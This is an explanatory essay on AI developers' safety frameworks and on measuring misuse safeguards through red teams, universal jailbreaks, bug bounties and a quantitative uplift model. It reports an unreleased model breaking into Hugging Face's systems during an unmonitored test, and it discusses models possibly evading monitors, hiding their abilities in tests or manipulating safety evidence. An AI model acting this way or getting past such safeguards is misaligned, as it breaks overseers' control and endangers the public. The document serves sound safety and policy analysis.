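Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, it recommends that developers have security roughly at RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop most state-sponsored groups. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it means a model could clearly cross the threshold without obliging Anthropic to meet the security standard it recommends.

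Google DeepMind builds its policy around "Critical Capability Levels". In the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and described how it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), released in April, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a stronger security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgment.

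### What happened when a model reached Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold, Critical, for the first time. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had. It released Astra two days later.

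The wording required exploits for flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI reported a perfect score on a public benchmark of known flaws and strong results on an internal set of 20 newer ones, where the model also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two systems may not count as "many". To its credit, OpenAI took the cautious reading, but a less cautious company could have waited for more systems under the same wording.

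It is harder to say whether OpenAI did what the threshold required. The framework calls for halting development until the company has specified a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be at Critical. It then continued some of Astra's training and testing under stricter controls, but kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted a large paused run on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place, and announced the Critical designation four days later.

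OpenAI can say that it had to halt only once it was sure the model had reached the threshold, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. A critic can answer that "cannot rule out" should count as reaching the threshold. The critic could cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy written to satisfy regulators, in which the company says it has treated models that way before. Both readings of the rule are reasonable. If the rule had stated how confident OpenAI must be before it has to halt, that would have settled the matter in advance.

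The standard for release was even less specific. OpenAI reported that, in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added other layers of protection, including classifiers (models that screen activity for signs of misuse) and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. It then judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. That judgement may well be right, but the framework contains no figure to compare with the 91.5%.

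Thresholds also depend on someone suspecting that a model is close to one. During a test earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

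In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. In November, OpenAI published a proposal for shared industry standards and an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. By early December it does not appear to have published the rewritten framework, so the April 2025 wording still stands.

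### What the law adds

Two laws now give these documents some force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's risk management criteria, including measurable risk tiers. In California, as Stelling and colleagues explain, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

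Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to follow those rules, but also to make them vaguer. A company that promises to test "as appropriate" is much less likely to be fined for a late test than one that promises to test every three months. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a legal document separate from their main policy. Anthropic says it wants the main policy to stay focused on its most important measures.

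OpenAI's legal document covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, its top tiers repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's Critical thresholds almost exactly. But the legal document defines the harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI had worked backwards from the amount of harm it would tolerate, the legal document's much stricter definition should have led to lower thresholds. The similar wording suggests that OpenAI didn't derive the thresholds from either definition.

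Requiring measurable tiers has not made the hard cases measurable. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It sets three tiers for loss of control but calls those exploratory too, except for self-improvement. A model reaches the third tier when its developer's monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading control. A developer could try to measure this by planting known evasions and counting how many its monitors catch, but a model that good at evasion might also hide its ability during the test.

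### What the scores of twelve frameworks measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation based in France, compared the twelve published frameworks with practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas and scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, even if only as a scenario. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it partially and in little detail gets 25%.

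Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The study calculated that a company matching the best score achieved by any company on each criterion would score 51% overall.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
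| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying when they apply. Copying competitors would help least with these thresholds. It would help more with governance, where, for most practices, at least one company already does fairly well. This difference makes sense because a company can borrow an audit committee from banking, but no other industry has a tested method for deciding how much help to a would-be poisoner is too much.

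The scores measure what companies have committed to on paper, in one type of document, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what it should. A company with excellent private practices would score badly if its framework were short, and a company that made detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. As an example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without the model card that its framework had led people to expect. The criteria also don't measure quality, so a company could get credit for having a threshold even if it were so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it.

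The choice of document also matters. This study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider safety work, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with a very different document.

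### Two thresholds that moved

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason. Their most striking case is again xAI, which set specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version. Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds, but it keeps a public log, so people can examine the reasons. In early February 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do this. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the assessments needed to rule it out had become "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which included a numerical test of whether AI could compress two years of progress,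 at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Readers soon noticed that this could mean two things. AI might double the rate at which models improve, or it might double researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement. The current policy gives an example using effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently algorithms use it. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), as much as in two normal years.

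Version 3.4, in July, addressed the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut a year's progress from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3, but AI brought it back up to 9. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, since two years at a factor of 3 also make 9, but progress would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It argues that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress is likely to stay steady if other causes keep slowing it as fast as AI speeds it up.

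This reason is coherent, but it leaves out part of the danger. In the example, half of the company's progress would come from AI systems doing research. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends treating safety evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it. That problem comes from relying on AI and would be just as serious even if progress didn't speed up. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings partly addresses this danger, but with a lower standard of evidence.

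The baseline has also become harder to check. Version 3.0 used the years 2018 to 2024. The July version requires progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Anyone applying the threshold must now decide when AI's help became significant, and Anthropic offers the factor of 9 only as an illustration. The threshold matches the concern better than it did in February, but an outsider would have more trouble applying it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

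Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons has shifted from models that help develop them towards models that replace scarce experts. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by moderately resourced states. Its current threshold for known weapons similarly covers models that can "significantly help". But since a revision in May 2026, a model meets the threshold for new weapons only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It must enable a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to get from design to use without one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

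Suppose such a team has a 20% chance of success with a specialist and 2% without one, and that a model raises the 2% to 8%. Most people would call a fourfold increase substantial uplift. But the team would still do much worse than it would with a specialist, so the model has arguably not replaced one. The model could therefore cross a threshold for helping such a team without crossing one for replacing a specialist.

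Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it revised the wording in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording specifies the actor, the route, the harm and the baseline, which few thresholds do. If a shortage of experts is what currently prevents these weapons, AI that replaces the experts is the right concern. But no one can test for this directly, because the full test would be to make the weapon, so evaluators would have to use harmless stand-in tasks.

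Companies do narrow their thresholds as their models approach them, but this doesn't prove bad faith, because a developer learns most about a danger when its models are nearly capable of it. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only those working for highly sophisticated states. It argued that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a flaw in the safeguards than from theft. Critics can dispute that argument, but xAI gave no comparable one for its deletion.

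To show good faith, a company that changes a threshold could assess its next model against both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the results match, the change made no difference for that model. If the model crosses only the old threshold, readers will know that the company avoided stronger safeguards because of the new wording, and they can judge whether the reason for the change was good enough.

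### Rules fixed in advance, or arguments made later

These revisions reflect a disagreement about what a framework should be. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set their limits and safeguards before a danger appears. A statement that a developer "may consider" pausing falls short of this because it doesn't specify when the developer will pause. Setting limits and safeguards early lets staff, regulators and the public examine the plan while there is still time to change it, and a company that later lowers its standards has to do so openly.

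The first version of Anthropic's policy had rules precise enough for the company to identify its own breaches. When it reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to confirm the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in effective compute. Anthropic judged that these breaches had posed little risk to anyone, and it was probably right.

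The same review also shows the drawbacks of specific rules. Anthropic found that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to predict a model's abilities that accurately. It also stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the level it had originally chosen didn't justify them. That rule would have been easy to check, but it would have imposed expensive protections for the wrong reason.

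Version 3 of Anthropic's policy therefore asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of relying on fixed tests, and says which kinds of attacker the argument must address. Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. The best case for this approach is that it keeps the burden of proof on the developer. A model that passes a fixed test is cleared even if everyone involved suspects that the test missed something, whereas a developer making an argument has to address that suspicion. The developer can also use evidence that nobody had thought of when the company wrote the policy.

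The weakness is that somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the company must seek outside review of its risk reports only in some circumstances. An executive who wants to release a model will probably find the argument for releasing it stronger than other people do.

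The study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues can't settle this disagreement, because they score firm commitments higher than discretionary ones, though some of their criteria also reward outside audits. A policy built on arguments would therefore tend to lose points even if the arguments were excellent.

Anthropic has kept some precise rules. It promises a risk report every three to six months, a fully unredacted copy for at least 200 employees, and roughly once a year an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. An outsider could catch it breaking any of these promises. But the yearly check doesn't assess whether the risk was low, so Anthropic could pass it every year with reports that were on time and properly shared but didn't make a convincing case that the risk was low.

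A developer could have more of both. It can't know today which tests it will need in two years, but it does know a few weeks before testing a particular model. It could then write down which results would defeat its argument, as Zhang wants developers to register an attacker profile. For example, it might commit to treating the model as over the weapons threshold if teams using it on the stand-in tasks score at least 80% as well as teams with a specialist. Critics could dispute the 80% figure, and the company could change it for its next model, but it could no longer choose the figure after seeing the score.

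## Once the threat is written down, how is a safeguard's strength measured?

To say in advance which result would count as failure, a developer needs a number that reflects how hard its safeguards are to defeat. The easiest number to collect is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that two models can score about equally well on ordinary harmful requests and still differ greatly in how easily someone can bypass their safeguards.

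A refusal rate measured under attack is better, but it still leaves out the attacker's effort. OpenAI's figure for Astra is 91.5%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. Those might take ten minutes, or months if the company closed an account after three suspicious requests and checked the identity of anyone opening a new one. Researchers therefore try to measure how much time or money an attacker has to spend.

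This approach is most developed for misuse by a novice, because a developer can say fairly precisely who the novice is, what help the novice would need and what harm could follow.

### Five steps for testing safeguards

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out a five-step process for developers and includes a template for them to fill in.

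After stating what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, a developer lists the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some deny dangerous users access, and some keep the other safeguards effective as new attacks appear. The developer then gathers evidence from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks, and asks outsiders to collect or check it. It also schedules repeat tests, since a safeguard that works at release may not work six months later. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule together justify claiming that the safeguards prevent what they must, and lets outsiders criticise its reasoning.

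Anthropic's May 2025 report on its own safeguards follows almost the same order. It starts with the required standard and the threat model, then covers the safeguards, the test results, a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and plans for further testing.

A company could follow all five steps and still declare any result sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing part as a choice of what to measure and what value to require at a given level of risk. Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues work through one way of making that choice for an imaginary developer in their 2025 paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

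### From a red team to a curve

Without safeguards, the developer's model would help a novice cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, which specifies two of the six attributes in Zhang's attacker profiles. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would want along one route to the harm. Members of a red team then try to get the answers out of the safeguarded model, using any wording and as many conversations as they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). It also records how long each red-teamer has spent, and plots each person's time against the requests fulfilled.

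How the hours are spread across requests matters as much as the total. Suppose a red-teamer testing one safeguard spends 30 hours on the first request and an hour on each request after that, while a red-teamer testing another spends three hours on every request. Five requests take 34 hours against the first safeguard and 15 against the second, but 100 requests take 129 hours against the first and 300 against the second. The first safeguard therefore looks stronger against someone who needs five answers but much weaker against someone who needs 100.

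The red-teamer with the slow start has probably found a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works on nearly any request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies contrasts universal jailbreaks with getting a model to say something toxic once. Many of the worst harms would take a long series of exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working.

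The result applies to real attackers only if the red team is at least as good as they are. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards and gives them whatever a novice could get, including a cash budget, other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They earn a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to delay a release. They can also pick the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Real red teams sometimes get more help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks.

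Red-teamers may also know the answers already, especially if the developer uses harmless stand-in questions whose answers are online. They can then spot a wrong answer immediately, while a novice might waste weeks following it. In the main version of the test, red-teamers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty. This makes their job easier than the novice's, so the test tends to underestimate the safeguards.

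Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its own red team, the team would spend its time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be erratic. So the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their curves for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use. If a new account takes ten hours to get, and a red-teamer triggers four bans while fulfilling 20 requests, the developer adds 40 hours to the curve.

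A similar difficulty arises because the imaginary company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who found a jailbreak in the morning could work through the entire set of requests before the next update. But a real novice might be able to use only three answers a day, because the project itself would take up the rest of the time, and might find the jailbreak blocked the next morning. The test therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

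### The uplift model

These curves show how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. To find out whether that is enough, Clymer and colleagues convert the delay into an amount of harm per year. Their model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
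| f_T(t) | How attackers are spread out by the time t they are willing to spend | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per week to an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
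| E(r) | Total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E(r) |

Uplift, U, is now a difference in risk, R, which means expected damage per year:

U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success across attempts of different lengths, weighting each length by how common it is. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the expected damage.

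In the published paper, the equation for R(none) contains p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines p_none for R(none). Anyone who followed the printed equation would subtract the unguarded model's risk, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would seem to make the world safer than having no AI.

One more equation brings in the red team's results:

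p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made so far. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a week, so Q = 10. Twenty requests would take two weeks with an unguarded model. If getting them past the safeguards takes another two weeks, then E(20) = 2 and the novice needs four weeks in total. The chance of success after four weeks with safeguards therefore equals the chance after two weeks without them.

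### An invented example

Suppose experts expect ten attempts a year. They think 70% of attackers will give up after 4 weeks, 25% after 12 weeks and 5% after 30 weeks. The red team finds that the safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so someone who spends 12 weeks gets only as far as they would in 6 weeks without safeguards. The company has set a limit of 0.05 added successes a year, or one every 20 years.

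| Time spent | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 weeks | 25% | 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| 30 weeks | 5% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.0075 | 0.16 | 0.052 |
| Successes added by the AI | | | 0.1525 | 0.0445 |

With only three groups of attackers, the integral becomes a sum. For the safeguarded model, it is 10 × (0.7 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.04) = 0.052 expected successes a year. Without AI there would be 0.0075, so the model adds 0.0445. Without safeguards, the model would have added about three times the limit, and the safeguards bring the increase just under it. If each success caused 1,000 deaths, the company would be claiming that its model adds 44.5 expected deaths a year, against a limit of 50.

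The most patient attackers are only one in 20, but they account for about a third of the added successes. If the experts were wrong about patience and the three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of attackers, there would be 0.023 successes without AI and 0.115 with the safeguarded model. The model would add 0.092, almost twice the limit, so the same safeguard would fail even though the red team's results hadn't changed. To pass, the safeguard would have to roughly triple the time an attacker needs, which would bring the added successes down to about 0.042 if success rates rise linearly between the known points.

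Averages can mislead here too. Suppose half of the original attackers find a working jailbreak online and lose no time, while the other half take three times as long. Attackers still take twice as long on average, but on the same straight-line assumption the model adds about 0.087 successes a year instead of 0.0445. Slowing the second half further can't make up for the half that the safeguards never slowed. The developer therefore needs a curve for each red-teamer rather than a single average.

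### One month to respond

A passing result describes the safeguards only as they were during the test. After release, far more people look for weaknesses, and one of them may publish a jailbreak that a novice can copy. So the imaginary developer keeps the red team working for as long as the model is available, perhaps through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. If predicted risk exceeds the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

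Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary, but they test whether it is short enough. They simulate a year or more of attempts starting at random times, then make the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a company that reacts within one month has time to spare.

The delay arises because attackers still have most of their work ahead of them. In the invented example, someone eight weeks into an attempt has made as much progress as an unguarded user would in four, and has a 0.5% chance of success. If the safeguards hold, another four weeks raises that chance to 1%. If they collapse, it rises to about 1.7%, which is still below the 3% that 12 unguarded weeks would have given.

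The simulation assumes that a model with broken safeguards is as useful as one that never had any. This used to be open to doubt, since a jailbreak might make the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the assumption with tests that included jailbreaks from British and American government red teams. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak making the model much less useful to an attacker.

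The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which is harder to believe. News that a leading model will now help with weapons could attract people who would never have tried otherwise. The developer can run the simulation with a sudden rise in attempts, but experts would have to guess the size of the rise.

The developer can then write its safety case, arguing that the model adds serious risk only through the tested route, that risk on this route stays below the limit while the safeguards and the one-month rule are in force, and that both will remain in force. Each claim depends on smaller ones, such as that the red team is more competent than the average novice, so a critic can challenge a particular step rather than the company's general attitude to safety.

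### How long safeguards hold in practice

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though finding one has become much harder for some systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the newer model's, about 40 times as long. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

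This comparison covers only two models, and part of the difference arises because the expert broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. If someone published the new attack, the next person might break the newer model in minutes too. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than an expert to devise such an attack. It also cautions that the answers an attacker gets may be inaccurate, and that a novice may not be able to use them.

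Seven hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but it is a small part of an attempt in the uplift model. Someone who works 40 hours a week for four weeks has 160 hours, so a seven-hour search would take less than 5% of that time if the jailbreak kept working afterwards. The safeguards in the invented example take up half. To take up half of a real novice's time, safeguards would have to be far harder for novices to get past than for experts, or bans and fixes would have to force the attacker to start over repeatedly. The seven-hour figure doesn't measure either of these.

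Protection also varies within a single model. AISI needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in one model, but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. It needed 20 minutes for a model with downloadable weights, whose users can switch off any separate classifier. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and AISI attributes most of it to how much effort the developer put into its defences.

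Developers of downloadable models can try removing dangerous material from the training data so that jailbreaks have less to uncover. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for models of proteins but might not keep working if someone retrained the model.

Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes a human expert a day to break may take much less effort for someone with the right software, so expert hours are becoming a poor measure of a safeguard's strength.

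Money may be a better measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

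The $14,000 figure is easy to compare with a threat model. The novice in the example safety case may have almost $30,000, so a result that holds up to $14,000 covers only about the lower half of that range. A safeguard that survives one set of attacks may also fail against others. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks.

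Such results also depend on how "universal" is defined. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires a jailbreak to succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Clymer and colleagues require it to produce the answers the unguarded model would give. An attack that worked on 80% of cyber requests and nothing else would meet only the leaderboard's definition, but it might still be enough for a novice planning a cyber attack.

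Results also depend heavily on who does the searching. On the two models that broke, expert-guided attacks found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. They also found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. A company that tested only biology would have reported a complete success, even though the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, in the other four areas.

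### Bug bounties and automated attackers

No company can hire every kind of attacker, so some pay the public to test their safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited people to get past a set of classifiers and extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part over about a week and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

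Whether that is a good result depends on the threat model. Most participants failed, so a lone novice would probably have failed too. But one success in a week is enough to defeat the safeguard if the winner sells the method or posts it online. The contest prize was also less than a novice might be able to spend, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them.

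Anthropic continued to run bounties for invited participants. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that from May 2025 it also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and public forums. Those reports matter for the half of the attackers in the invented example who don't have to discover anything themselves.

By 2026, Anthropic had begun to doubt that human testers would be enough. In its May roadmap, it set a goal of building a method, probably automated, that would do better than the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined. It wanted to prepare for more sophisticated attackers, including large teams working for governments.

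In October, Anthropic reported that it had done this, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. It compared its automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The system and the bounty participants had attacked three generations of the classifiers with the same eight questions, which gave 24 combinations. The system matched the best human entry in one combination and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

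The comparison is demanding because the system had to beat whichever person did best each time. But the 24 results are not independent tests, since the questions repeat and all three generations of classifiers come from Anthropic, which also built the attacker and judged whether it had met its own goal. Anthropic has promised a fuller account. The times aren't directly comparable, because bounty hunters may work a few evenings a week while software runs day and night, possibly in many copies.

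Anthropic's published results show that its system is a better attacker than the people it had been paying. They don't show how strong the classifiers are, because Anthropic didn't report how much useful information the system or the people obtained, or how long a novice would have needed. The results do give other developers a reason to check their own numbers. If a company estimated E(r) from a human bounty and assumed the estimate was cautious, an automated attacker may show that it wasn't.

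Anthropic says in the same document that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is a sensible admission, and a safety case with a one-month rule doesn't require that assurance, because the developer needs to bound the risk only for the next month, assuming the worst about its safeguards, and then do so again.

### Where the method stops working

The method needs a set of requests that represents what attackers will ask for, which is harder to assemble when there are more routes to harm. A novice who wants one particular pathogen faces fairly predictable problems, but one who wants to do damage with computers could write malware, trick an employee or look for a flaw in any of thousands of programs. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks that would be easiest to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble ordinary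 programming. If the red team can't complete even those, attackers probably can't complete the rest. But someone has to show that the chosen tasks are the easiest. AISI found a gap between two kinds of request to the same model, which shows how wrong the result could be if the developer chose badly.

Fast harms are a more basic problem because the one-month rule relies on the novice needing weeks of help, which gives the company time to notice a jailbreak and repair the damage. If a model could produce a working attack on a hospital's computers in an afternoon, the harm would be done before the next daily update. The same goes for any harm that takes only a few requests. Bans and repairs hinder an attacker over many requests, so they would help very little, and the safeguards would have to stop nearly every attempt the first time. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question.

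Acting outside the model may be more effective against these threats. A hospital that fixes its software faster lowers the attacker's chance of success, and one with good backups lowers D, the damage from each success. Both changes fit into the same equations. They would also protect against attackers who use another developer's model, which a developer's own safeguards cannot do.

Many of the inputs are still guesses. A red team can measure E(r), and capability tests can inform p_pre. But few people have attempted the worst harms, so there is little evidence of how many will try next year or how long they will persist. The example safety case lists only expert assessment as evidence for the model's parameters and assumptions, and for the claim that the requests are representative. The paper admits that some of the assumptions are false, presumably including the one that attempts are independent,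 since attackers can share a jailbreak. It argues that a developer can choose each assumption so that the error overstates the risk.

Cautious estimates can overstate the risk, though, because the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage are multiplied together. A developer that doubles each of them to be safe ends up with a risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations like this would raise false alarms. A company that has to restrict a useful model because of three cautious guesses will soon look for reasons to lower them, and the red team's results would not prevent it from doing so. Even accurate estimates would apply only to the safeguards that the red team faced. If those included a classifier, the estimates would not hold for traffic where it isn't running.

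An uplift trial that uses a jailbreak can measure how much a model helps people after its safeguards have failed, so this doesn't have to be inferred from a curve for the unguarded model. An appendix to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report gives preliminary results from one such trial, which used a recently discovered jailbreak. These trials still can't measure how many people will attempt an attack.

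For a number like that, a developer can at least publish the value at which its conclusion changes. In the invented example, the safeguards pass at ten or eleven attempts a year but fail at twelve, where the model adds 0.053 successes. Nobody can estimate attempts precisely enough to distinguish ten a year from twelve, so an honest company would not release the model based on that result. If the safeguards still passed at 100 attempts a year, the conclusion would hold even if the experts disagreed by a factor of ten.

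## Can a safeguard against "superhuman persuasion" be tested?

The uplift model works best when everyone agrees on what counts as a successful attack. Everyone agrees that releasing a pathogen is harmful, but people change one another's minds every day, mostly without harm. A chatbot also needs much the same ability to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory as to talk them into it. Before testing a safeguard against persuasion, a developer therefore has to decide which persuasion it should stop.

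### What the phrase leaves open

The term "superhuman" leaves open which humans the model must beat, whether they can prepare, and whether they compete in person or in writing, where a model can produce a page in a second.

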